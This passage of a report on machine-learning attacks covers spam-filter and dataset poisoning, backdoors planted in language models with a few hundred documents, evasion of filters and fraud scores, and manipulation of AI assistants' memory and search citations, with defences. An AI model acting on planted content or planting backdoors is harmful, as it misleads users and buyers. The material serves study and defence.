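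The 1% figure understates the size of the dictionary attack. With 204 attack messages, about 2% of the total, the attack mail contained between 6.4 and 7 times as many words as all the original mail. Each spelling-dictionary message was therefore about 340 times as long as an average one. A limit on message length would stop this version of the attack, but an attacker could respond with shorter lists of well-chosen words, and messages in a focused attack can be of ordinary length.

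### Doubts about whether it was practical

Graham-Cumming (2006) had reviewed the evidence two years before this experiment in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, an article for the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin*. Vendors' opinions at the time depended on what they sold. Those whose filters did not use Bayesian statistics said poisoning worked, while one that sold a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

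Most of the tests he reviewed concerned words that disguise a single message, but one involved training. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test data. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. But Lowd and Meek found in 2005 that retraining defeated all the attacks they tried, even when the new training data contained the attackers' messages.

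Graham-Cumming then tried his own attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. The filter retrained itself on everything it classified, so the new words made every genuine spam word look less typical of spam. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

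This flood would have cost about $27 at the price Kanich and colleagues found, a little under $80 per million messages. 101 delivered advertisements would earn about five cents at the rates in the invented refinancing campaign. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable". A filter's owner could defeat his attack by deleting rare words from the filter's records, or by training it on only some messages.

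The SpamBayes results partly answer this. Nelson and colleagues needed about a hundred messages instead of hundreds of thousands, and no feedback from the victim. Deleting rare words would not have helped, since every word in the dictionary had by then occurred in 101 messages. They also changed the aim from getting spam delivered to getting honest mail blocked. That aim suits a bidder, for whom one missing message may be worth thousands of dollars, better than a spammer, who would have to repeat the attack on every company's filter. Whether such attacks are "defeatable" is a separate question that depends on the defences described below.

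*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google anti-abuse specialist, describes advanced spammer groups that regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages to Gmail as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. In the running example, nine such reports on refinancing advertisements would have been enough, but Gmail learns from far more mail, which is presumably why the attempts were so large.

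Bursztein also describes attackers who use reports and ratings to attack other people's content. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app, and a post on a black market discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The overview gives no figures for how often such attempts succeeded or how much money they made.

### Fake customers in recommender systems

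Shops and film services often recommend products using collaborative filtering, which predicts a customer's rating of a product from the ratings of customers with similar tastes. An attacker can create fake customer profiles and use them to rate the attacker's product highly, while rating other products so that the profiles resemble those of real customers. Researchers call this shilling or profile injection.

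Suppose a shop predicts Ann's rating of a kettle by averaging the ratings of the ten most similar customers who have rated it. Their average is 2.8 stars, so the shop does not recommend the kettle. The manufacturer then adds fake customers who share Ann's other ratings and give the kettle five stars. If five of them replace honest customers in the group of ten, and the other five still average 2.8, the prediction rises to 3.9.

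The attacker has to make fake customers resemble Ann without seeing her ratings, and the known attacks do this in different ways. In a random attack, the fake customers rate a selection of other products at random. In an average attack, they give each product its average rating, which requires the attacker to know those averages. In a bandwagon attack, they give top marks to very popular products, because many real customers have rated those too. In a segment attack, they give top marks to products that a particular group likes, so a manufacturer of camping kettles might have its fake customers praise tents and sleeping bags.

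Researchers typically assume the attacker can add between 1% and 5% of all profiles. On a site with a million customers, 1% is 10,000 accounts. That may be affordable where anyone can rate anything, but it becomes expensive if the site counts only ratings from buyers of the product.

Some recommender systems compare products instead of customers. These are generally harder to manipulate, though bandwagon and segment attacks can still affect them. Owners can also look for fake profiles, which tend to resemble each other more than real customers do because one attacker creates many of them for one purpose. Min Gao and colleagues proposed grouping customers by similarity and ignoring any group whose members were suspiciously alike. On a public collection of film ratings, fake profiles shifted an ordinary system's predictions by 30–40%, but those of the protected system by only 5–10%.

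### Buying a share of a web-scale dataset

Spam filters and shops collect their own data, but developers of large image and language models take much of theirs from the web. For years it was unclear how an attacker would insert data into such a collection. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to do it.

The "split-view" attack exploits the way many image datasets are distributed, as lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the websites' domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million images.

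The attacker cannot change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone was enough. They chose addresses that an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. They got a harmless image flagged as unsafe for work more than 90% of the time.

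The other method, "frontrunning", targets Wikipedia. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can predict to within a minute when it will reach a given page and make a false edit just before. The correction then comes too late for that snapshot. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in this way.

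Both attacks have straightforward defences, but these have drawbacks. A dataset's maker can publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, for each image so that users can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted such checks. But websites also change images for harmless reasons. By August 2022, about 183 million of the images in LAION-400M differed from the originals, and a strict check would have discarded them all. Wikipedia could snapshot articles in random order or delay new edits until moderators have had time to check them, which would make the snapshots slightly older.

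### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers had long expressed the budget of an attacker targeting a language model as a share of the training data. This implies that larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker must plant more of it to reach the same share, such as 0.1%. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each of these documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and was meant to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

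The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. If this pattern holds for larger models, collecting more data makes poisoning easier, because the attacker has more places to plant the same 250 documents.

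It is less clear that anyone could profit from this attack. Making a model produce gibberish does not sell a product, although a company might like an assistant to do so whenever someone mentions a rival. A rival's name, unlike an artificial trigger, already occurs in many ordinary documents, so overriding them might take far more than 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They planted the documents in their own training data and did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

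Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, come closer to a commercial attack. They consider someone who posts comments on other people's websites, and multiply three probabilities to estimate how often such a comment would end up in training data:

P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

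An attacker who needed 250 documents in the final collection would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. Graf and colleagues inserted comments into saved copies of pages, not real websites, and ran the copies through the published filters of one open dataset, so other developers' filters may give different results. They also found that programmatic advertisements, which software places on web pages automatically, would not work, because the version of the page that crawlers usually save does not include the advertisement's text.

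They then tested whether such comments could change a model's preference between two brands: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, or Pfizer and Moderna. In the strongest test, 0.1% of the training text consisted of short exchanges that favoured one brand. The table shows the share of new comparisons in which the model assigned a higher probability to the favoured brand's answer.

| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
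|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After instruction tuning | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, removed most of the effect, and more in large models than in small ones. Customers use tuned models, so the bottom row is the one that matters to a carmaker.

To get the result in that row, an attacker would need to place roughly 10,000 comments in the training data. The model learned from about 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 0.001% is 520,000, and a comment is around 50 tokens. If only 0.13% of attempts succeed, the attacker has to try about 8 million pages to gain 2.3 percentage points in a model that is tiny by current standards. Paying a Chinese firm a few hundred dollars a month for a place in an assistant's answers, without changing the training data, looks like much better value.

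Later training does not always remove the poison. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studies models that carry out tasks, reports an experiment with a backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. A case counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The backdoor succeeded in only 0.2% of cases after initial training, but in 20% to 24% after three kinds of further training. A test straight after initial training would have missed it almost completely. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the poison made up 0.1% of a training set of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study.

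### Evidence of profit

These experiments on web data and language models show that an attack is feasible, or in most cases that only one stage of it is. None shows that anyone has made money. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already bought expired domains to poison two image datasets. They found no such signs in one dataset and a single domain that fitted the pattern in the other, but its new owner was only showing advertisements.

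The evidence about financially motivated attackers comes from older systems. The Gmail campaigns are the clearest case, since spammers were unlikely to keep up such an effort for its own sake, but their profits are unknown. The fake reviews that He and colleagues tracked raised sales, but they may have done so by persuading shoppers directly, so the extra sales do not measure what the sellers gained by misleading a learning algorithm. Nelson and colleagues' bidder remains hypothetical. A successful attack of that kind would leave few traces, because the customer would never learn that an offer was missing.

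### Removing outliers

An owner can try to remove the poison before training, usually by discarding whatever looks unusual. This defence assumes that poison has to differ from honest data to change the model.

1. Calculate the centre of each class, spam and legitimate, from all the training data, including any poison.
2. Measure how far each message lies from the centre of its class.
3. Discard the most distant 5% in each class.
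4. Train on the rest.

Koh and colleagues tested this and four other detectors. One of the four measures distance only along the line between the two centres. The other three discard, respectively, points that are far from their nearest neighbours, points that a preliminary model fits badly, and points that do not follow the main patterns of variation in the data. The detectors stopped every earlier attack that Koh and colleagues tried, so outlier removal works against an attacker who has not prepared for it.

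They then designed attacks to evade the detectors. A detector based on nearest neighbours checks whether a point is isolated, so the attacker places the poison in tight clusters, where each poisoned point has close neighbours. The theorem about two points implies that this does not make the attack less effective. If the owner deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random variation to the copies. A detector based on distance from the centre is harder to manipulate, because a small amount of poison barely moves the centre, so the attacker instead looks for the most harmful points that lie just inside the distance limit.

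On a set of real emails, adding poisoned emails equal to 3% of the training data, about 124 messages, raised the filter's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the detectors. On film reviews, the error rate rose from 12% to 29%. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the training data, the test data and the training procedure, so a real spammer would probably do worse. The poisoned emails were also lists of word counts that did not have to form sentences, so a person reading them might have noticed, although the detectors are meant for collections too large for anyone to read.

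The same study found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning worse. A simpler model is less able to fit the few poisoned points as exceptions, so those points pull the whole boundary between the classes towards themselves.

Outlier removal also did badly against a targeted attack on an image classifier. In *Witches' Brew* (2020), the attacker slightly altered 2,000 images, 4% of a standard training set. A filter that discarded 500 suspicious images caught 248 of the poisoned ones on average, while discarding 500 at random would have caught 200. The filter left about 1,750 poisoned images in place and removed 252 good ones.

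Outlier removal can easily catch a dictionary attack in email because the messages are enormous, but a focused message about a rival's products can look like any other spam.

### Reject On Negative Impact

The owner can measure how a message affects the filter instead of judging whether it looks strange. Nelson and colleagues proposed this in 2008 as Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, and Barreno and colleagues tested a refined version in 2010. It starts with about 1,000 messages that the owner already trusts.

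1. Set aside 50 of the trusted messages, half of them spam, for calibration.
2. From the rest, draw a small training set of 100 messages and a quiz set of another 100. Do this three times.
3. For each new message, train one filter on the small training set alone and another on the same set plus the new message.
4. Count how many more quiz messages the second filter gets wrong, and average this over the three draws.
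5. Do the same for the calibration messages, to learn how much harm an ordinary message does by chance.
6. Reject the new message if it does much more harm than that. The threshold is three standard deviations from the median.

The training sets are small, so a single message has a visible effect. In the running example, one harmless message containing "refinance" lowers the advertisement's score from 3.9 to 3.5 when the company trains on all 1,000 messages. No decision changes, so the test would detect nothing, even though nine such messages together let the campaign through. In a training set of 100, each message has about ten times as much effect.

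RONI rejected every dictionary message. The next table shows how SpamBayes treated legitimate mail when the attacker supplied 1% of the roughly 1,000 messages in an inbox. The "ideal" attack includes every possible word, which is possible only in simulation.

| Situation | Delivered | Marked "unsure" | Marked as spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no RONI | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Spelling dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
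| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Ideal attack | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Any of these attacks, with RONI | 95% | 4.6% | 0.3% |

Against the focused attack, RONI achieved much less.

| Share of the target's words that the attacker guessed | Targets delivered without RONI | Targets delivered with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

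Even when the attacker guessed every word of the target message, RONI rejected only a quarter of the attack messages, and about four in five targets still failed to reach the inbox. RONI measures harm on a test set of old mail, but the attack is aimed at one message that has yet to arrive. Unless a message in the test set resembles the rival's offer, the attack messages do no harm that RONI can measure. An owner who knew which message to protect could add a similar one to the test set, but the bidder has chosen the target, and the owner has no reason to suspect that message will be attacked.

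RONI has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It rejected about 3% of honest training messages. The share of legitimate mail delivered fell from 97% to 95%, though the share of spam caught rose from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long in an unoptimised version. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI may reject the first examples of a new type of spam, which the filter most needs to learn from, because they differ from the spam it has already been trained on.

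### Other ways to limit the damage

Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's cut-offs. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. With cut-offs recalculated from the data, the filter no longer marked any legitimate mail as spam. But it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the inbox, so users had to sort it themselves.

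Another approach, which NIST lists under robust training, is to train several models and take the majority vote of their predictions. If a company divided its 1,000 messages among 50 models, nine poisoned messages could reach at most nine of them, too few to change a clear majority. This is the same idea as the median of means, and it has the same drawback: each model would learn from only 20 messages.

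Bursztein recommends comparing each new model with the previous one on the same traffic, and releasing it only if it correctly classifies a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content. These checks can catch a large campaign like the ones against Gmail but, like RONI, they miss poisoning aimed at a single future message. He also advises limiting how many training examples any one user or internet address can contribute. This limit does not depend on recognising poisoned examples, so disguising them does not help the attacker. To get around it, the attacker needs more accounts, which are sold on black markets.

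## Attacks through the data a deployed system receives

These limits don't apply to evasion, in which an attacker changes the model's input rather than the model. An attacker who can't reach the training data, or doesn't want to wait for the next retraining, can still attempt it, for example by rewording a spam message. More people can attempt evasion than any other attack, since anyone who can send an email can try to get past a spam filter.

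### The cheapest change that still pays

A spammer starts with the advertisement that would sell best if no filter existed. Each change that helps it past the filter may also make it sell less. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore treat evasion as a problem of cost:

choose x′ to minimise a(x′), subject to f(x′) = "legitimate"

Here f is the model, x′ is the message the spammer sends, and a(x′) is what the spammer loses by sending it instead of the ideal message. In the simplest version, each change to the ideal message has a fixed cost, and a(x′) is the sum of these costs. Removing the product's name costs far more than adding a stray word. The attack makes money only if a(x′) is smaller than the profit the ideal message would have made by getting through.

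Suppose a filter adds up word weights, gives an advertisement a score of 5, and blocks everything above 2. The spammer knows four harmless words worth −0.8 each:

5 − 4 × 0.8 = 1.8

Three words would leave the score at 2.6, and a fourth would get the message through. Deleting "refinance" might lower the score further, but recipients would then not know what was for sale.

In the invented campaign described earlier, 10 million copies cost $1,000 and would bring in $5,000 if they all arrived. If each word added to evade the filter puts off 5% of the remaining buyers, four words reduce the income to about $4,070, leaving a profit of about $3,070. With 31 words the profit is about $20, and with 32 the campaign loses money. The filter's owner can therefore make the campaign unprofitable by forcing the spammer to add 32 words, even if evasion is still possible. In practice, spammers can often put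 the padding where few readers will see it, so each word puts off far fewer buyers.

Most research poses a different problem. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, give the usual form, which is to find an x′ that the model gets wrong while

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The left side measures the size of the change, and ε is a fixed limit. For a picture, the limit might be that no pixel becomes more than 3% brighter or darker, so that a person wouldn't notice.

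The size of a change is easy to calculate but can be a poor guide to what it costs the attacker. An owner who assumed that spammers would add at most three words would call the filter in the example secure, although adding a fourth costs the spammer only about $210 in sales. Replacing "refinancing" with "gardening" changes one word but ruins the advertisement. A phisher who leaves out a bank's logo changes thousands of pixels but may still collect passwords. Size limits suit images best, and of the 88 papers that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, 63% tested their methods on image data, while only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection.

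### Good words

A good-word attack pads spam with words typical of legitimate mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a rate that partly reflected users' labelling mistakes.

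The first attacks assumed a spammer who gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had already used them that they had become a sign of spam. Common English words worked, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them. The best method was to pick words that are frequent in news reports or online discussions but rare in spam, which took 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. Naive Bayes calculates its weights in much the same way, so the spammer was in effect building a rough copy of the filter from public text.

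### Learning a filter by asking it

A spammer with a test account behind the filter can do better. Lowd and Meek's basic method works as follows.

1. Take a legitimate message that the filter accepts and a spam message that it blocks.
2. Turn the first into the second one word at a time, submitting each version, until the filter's answer changes. The last two versions differ by one word, so both are probably close to the cut-off.
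3. Add a dictionary word to the version that the filter only just blocks. If the filter now accepts it, the word is a good one.
4. Repeat with other words until the list is long enough.

A longer method finds the strongest good words by testing them against spam words. If adding a good word gets a message accepted despite an extra spam word, the good word must outweigh the spam word.

| Attack | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, maximum entropy | Queries |
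|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing words from public text | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Finding any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Finding the strongest good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

At the 2008 price of a little under $80 per million messages, 62,000 queries would cost about $5 to send. The invented campaign would lose more than $700 with 59 stray words, but with 29 it would make about $125 after paying for the queries. Lowd and Meek point out that the value of a word list depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. They consider 100,000 queries reasonable for a mailing of 10 million, but even 10,000 may be too many for a filter with 1,000 accounts. A small company with its own filter is therefore a less attractive target than Hotmail.

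The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody attacked it, but nine words were enough to defeat it because it gave a few words very large weights. Stronger regularisation, which shrinks the weights, raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, though naive Bayes was still harder to evade. Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularisation can make poisoning worse, so adjusting it to defend against one attack may make the system more vulnerable to another.

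In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek also prove that an attacker can get a message accepted with close to the fewest possible changes, without working out the whole filter. Their proof covers filters that add up word weights, and counts every added or removed word equally. The attacker starts with any message the filter accepts and treats it as the advertisement plus a long list of changes. The algorithm undoes a change whenever the message would still pass without it, and replaces two changes with a single new one where it can. When it can do neither, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. If some accepted message had fewer than half as many changes, its most effective change would do more to get the message past the filter than the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the algorithm could still make a swap.

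This algorithm never found a pair of messages to start from in 16% of attempts against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, although Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually get round this by trying other messages. When it did find a pair, it came within 17% of the lowest possible cost in more than half of the tests and never exceeded that cost by more than 50%. It was slow, typically needing 261,000 queries against naive Bayes with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and 23,000 queries with a list of 1,000 random words.

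### Following the gradient

In a neural network, a word or pixel has no fixed weight, because its effect depends on the rest of the input. An attacker who has the model can instead compute the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. They shift every part slightly in the direction that lowers the score, trim the total change if it exceeds the limit, compute the gradient again, and repeat. For a filter that adds up word weights, the gradient is the list of weights.

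This attack can work even when no single change is noticeable. For example, a model might score a picture of 10,000 pixels by multiplying each pixel's brightness, between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. If the attacker changes every pixel by 0.04 in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.04 = 4, enough to take a picture from 5 to 1. Each pixel is a non-robust feature of the kind described earlier, and the attacker uses all of them at once.

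An attacker who doesn't have the model can compute gradients on a substitute and hope that the altered input also fools the original. The attacker must also be able to make the changes in a real input. The computed change might include a third of the word "meeting", but a spammer can only include the whole word or leave it out. Apruzzese and colleagues describe two attacks on speech recognition whose designers used their knowledge of sound instead of gradients. One of the two teams reported that existing gradient methods could not be used directly on real speech systems.

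### What phishers did in July 2022

Reports of criminals using any of these methods are scarce. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They therefore studied the commercial phishing detector mentioned earlier. It uses several image classifiers to examine a page's logo, layout and forms, and passes the page to human analysts when its classification is uncertain.

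The researchers restricted the search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find the 100 suspicious pages mentioned earlier. The other 98% were unlike the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo or often changed its background. So drift and gaps in the training data seem to have caused far more of the detector's uncertainty than attackers did.

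The 100 pages used the following tactics, some of them in combination.

| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Most of these tactics interfere with the software that reads text in an image, and phishers have used such tricks for decades. One page, for example, asked for a "Passwrd". The tricks take little skill or computing time, so their main drawback for phishers is probably that they fool fewer people, since a page without a logo looks less like a bank's. The winners of the 2021 evasion contest also relied on their knowledge of how web pages work.

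The study cannot show how often phishers succeed. When the detector is uncertain about a page, it sends the page to an analyst, who may still block it, so some of these tactics may only have delayed a block briefly. The researchers left out the pages that the detector confidently passed, which would include any complete successes. They also judged the pages by eye, so they could easily have missed changes designed to be invisible. The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks, but they may also use subtler ones that it missed.

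### Accounts that look both richer and more honest

A company that publishes false accounts has to mislead two kinds of reader. Investors look at earnings per share, the profit that belongs to each share. Regulators and analysts may use the same accounts to calculate a fraud score. Raff and colleagues studied one of the most widely used, the M-score, which is a weighted sum of eight financial ratios with fixed weights. A result above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The weights are public, so a company can calculate its own score before it files, without querying the regulator's system.

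The two aims conflict because fake profit brings in no cash, and one of the eight ratios compares the gap between profit and cash with total assets. This ratio has a weight of 4.679, so fake profit worth 1% of total assets raises the score by about 0.05. The company then has to lower the score elsewhere. Suppose it has sales of 100, production costs of 60 and overheads of 20, all the same as the year before. If it moves 4 from production costs to overheads in its accounts, its profit stays the same but the score falls by about 0.08, enough to hide fake profit worth about 1.8% of total assets.

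Raff and colleagues simulated such changes on 979 annual reports from 402 American companies with confirmed fraud. A program altered the entries, each by at most 5%, 10%, 20% or 40%. It could use only methods that accountants and lawyers recognised from real frauds, such as inventing sales or recording repairs as new equipment, and the totals still had to add up. An attack succeeded if earnings per share rose and the M-score fell.

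| What the program tried to improve | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The M-score only | 2–5% |
| Earnings per share only | 9–13% |
| The average of the two | 2–4% |
| Whichever of the two was doing worse | 49–66% |

The last method is the paper's own. The simple average failed partly because the two measures have very different scales.

Raff and colleagues summarise the gain as earnings inflated by 100–200% in about half of cases, but the average increases in their results are only 33–58%. They calculate these percentages by dividing the change by the average of the old and new values, so tripled earnings count as a 100% increase, and any change from a loss to a profit, however small, counts as 200%.

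Nobody has observed a company doing this. The simulation counts any fall in the M-score as a success, even if the score stays above −1.78, and it includes no auditor who asks to see the invoices. It does show that a fraud score with public weights can be misleading when the company that supplies the figures knows the formula.

### What assistants read and remember

The web pages that an AI assistant retrieves and the facts it stores are deployment data, so this report calls manipulating them evasion. The press and some security specialists call it "poisoning". For example, ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American organisation MITRE, has an entry for "memory poisoning". The distinction matters because an owner can delete a false page or memory, but usually has to retrain a model that was trained on false data. Manipulating stored memory does resemble poisoning in that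 a single click can affect many later answers.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported about 50 prompts from 31 companies that all tried to plant a lasting preference in AI assistants. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one was a security company. Microsoft found the prompts in links sent by email, so it would have missed any that appeared only on websites. In a demonstration with a fictional website, one click added the site to an assistant's stored list of trusted sources. Microsoft did not measure whether the real prompts changed any recommendations.

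These links are hard to defend against. Microsoft's safeguards include separating the user's instructions from outside content, but these links fill in the request as though the user had typed it. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a website may trust the comments strangers leave there too.

The evidence for the Reddit campaigns that Koebler reported in June 2026 comes from the biohacking forum's moderators, who responded by banning all new posts about peptides and hormone treatments. The ban also stopped honest users from posting about these subjects. The moderators did not test whether any chatbot's answers had changed. A later article by Koebler quotes researchers who found that 13 words on a site like Reddit could make AI agents produce spam "pretty consistently" if the agents retrieved them.

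An attacker's content must also be retrieved, and Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how hard this is in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They asked ten AI search services the same set of questions, collected 17,211 citations, and found that a few websites received a large share of them. On the service where citations were most concentrated, 20 websites received 70.8% of them. They then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited websites. Both steps were easy or moderately easy on 15 of the platforms. Reddit was harder because new users must build up a reputation and moderators delete many posts.

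For the main experiment, in April 2026, they wrote articles about a made-up concept, an opinion on an existing subject, and a made-up product, and published them on nine platforms. Each article included distinctive details, such as invented names and figures, that no service had mentioned before, so any detail that later appeared in an answer must have come from the articles.

| Subject | Services that cited the articles, out of 10 | Answers citing them | Answers repeating a planted detail |
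|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Made-up product | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only services that cited the articles within a week, counting from the day each service first cited one. Across all 1,004 answers that week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. In another test with ten different invented subjects, nine led to at least one citation or repeated detail.

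Where the articles appeared mattered more than their number. In all five comparisons, an article on a frequently cited platform showed up before a matching article on a rarely cited one. On one rarely cited platform, it took 20 posts to have any effect, and 40 posts on the researchers' own website had none within a week. Liu and colleagues also bought an AI-placement firm's cheapest service, which published 13 posts for $14 in under half an hour. Within another hour, the Chinese assistant Doubao had cited one and repeated its invented details.

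A made-up concept is the easiest target, because no other page discusses it. A company that wants to be recommended as the best invoicing software has to compete with everything already written about its rivals. In the experiment, the made-up product came closest to that situation, and fewer than one in twenty answers repeated its planted details. Liu and colleagues say they have not shown reliable control over recommendations. Even a citation is worth something to a seller if readers click on it, but the experiment did not measure clicks or sales.

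The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the one about the made-up concept four days later, probably from a stored copy.

### Manipulation or mere error

Calling a wrong answer manipulation requires evidence that somebody tried to cause it and that the attempt worked. Both are shown by the planted details in Liu and colleagues' experiment and by a case Landymore mentions, in which a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater. Microsoft's prompts and the Reddit posts are evidence only of an attempt. None of these cases shows that a company made money from a changed answer.

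Podqi's November 2026 test of risky shops establishes neither, because Podqi did not investigate what the shops' operators had done. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the test covered 6,795 answers, an average of 45 per brand. Risky shops appeared most often in answers about small brands and in answers to certain questions, such as which regional websites a brand has. This fits the result for the made-up concept, since a false page has little competition when few other pages cover the subject.

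An error costs the user more when the assistant can spend money. An attacker who deceives such an agent doesn't then have to persuade a person, so the same success rate produces more sales. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 Christmas shopping trips by nine AI models, which fell for a plainly fake offer on 37% of the trips. Claude Opus never did, which suggests that the weakness is not inherent in shopping agents.

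### Training on the attacks

The most direct defence against evasion is adversarial training, which works as follows.

1. Train the model on ordinary messages.
2. For each spam message, find the change that lowers its score the most, within the budget the attacker is assumed to have.
3. Put the altered messages into the training data, still labelled as spam.
4. Train again and return to step 2, since the new model has different weak points.

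In the running example, the best single word to add to the 100 refinancing advertisements is "meeting". If the company adds it to all of them and retrains the filter, the word occurs in 105 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, and its weight rises from −3.0 to almost zero. The altered advertisement now scores about 4.0 instead of 0.9, so the filter blocks it. But the filter also blocks the bank adviser's honest message about a meeting to discuss refinancing, which it previously delivered.

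The spammer can switch to another word. If "agenda" is as typical of legitimate mail as "meeting" used to be, adding it brings the score back down to about 1.0. Further rounds of training would deal with "agenda" and then other harmless words, until none could outweigh "refinance". But the training changed messages only by adding words, so it does nothing to stop a spammer from writing "ref1nance", which removes the one word the filter depends on.

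Lowd and Meek tested a single round of retraining on the Hotmail filters. Before retraining, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam when attacked with their word lists, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack, and did no worse on unaltered spam. However, the test used the same word lists as the training, so the attacker could not search for new words. The first search had taken only about 3,000 to 4,000 queries. Lowd and Meek assumed, and hoped, that owners could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists.

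They thought two other defences were less promising. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but they suggested in 2005 that a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs copied from the internet, or have a language model write sentences around them. A filter could also give some wrong answers on purpose to confuse anyone testing it, but the spammer would only have to repeat each test several times, and honest users would suffer from the extra errors.

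A general problem is that the changes a system is trained to withstand differ from the changes it meets in use. A phishing detector trained to withstand tiny changes to pixels has not learned to handle a cropped logo. Apruzzese and colleagues report that experts could easily fool even malware detectors prepared for attack. Developers can train an AI assistant to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, but Liu and colleagues' articles contained no instructions. They looked like normal evidence, which an assistant cannot ignore and still be useful for search.

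### Features that are expensive to change

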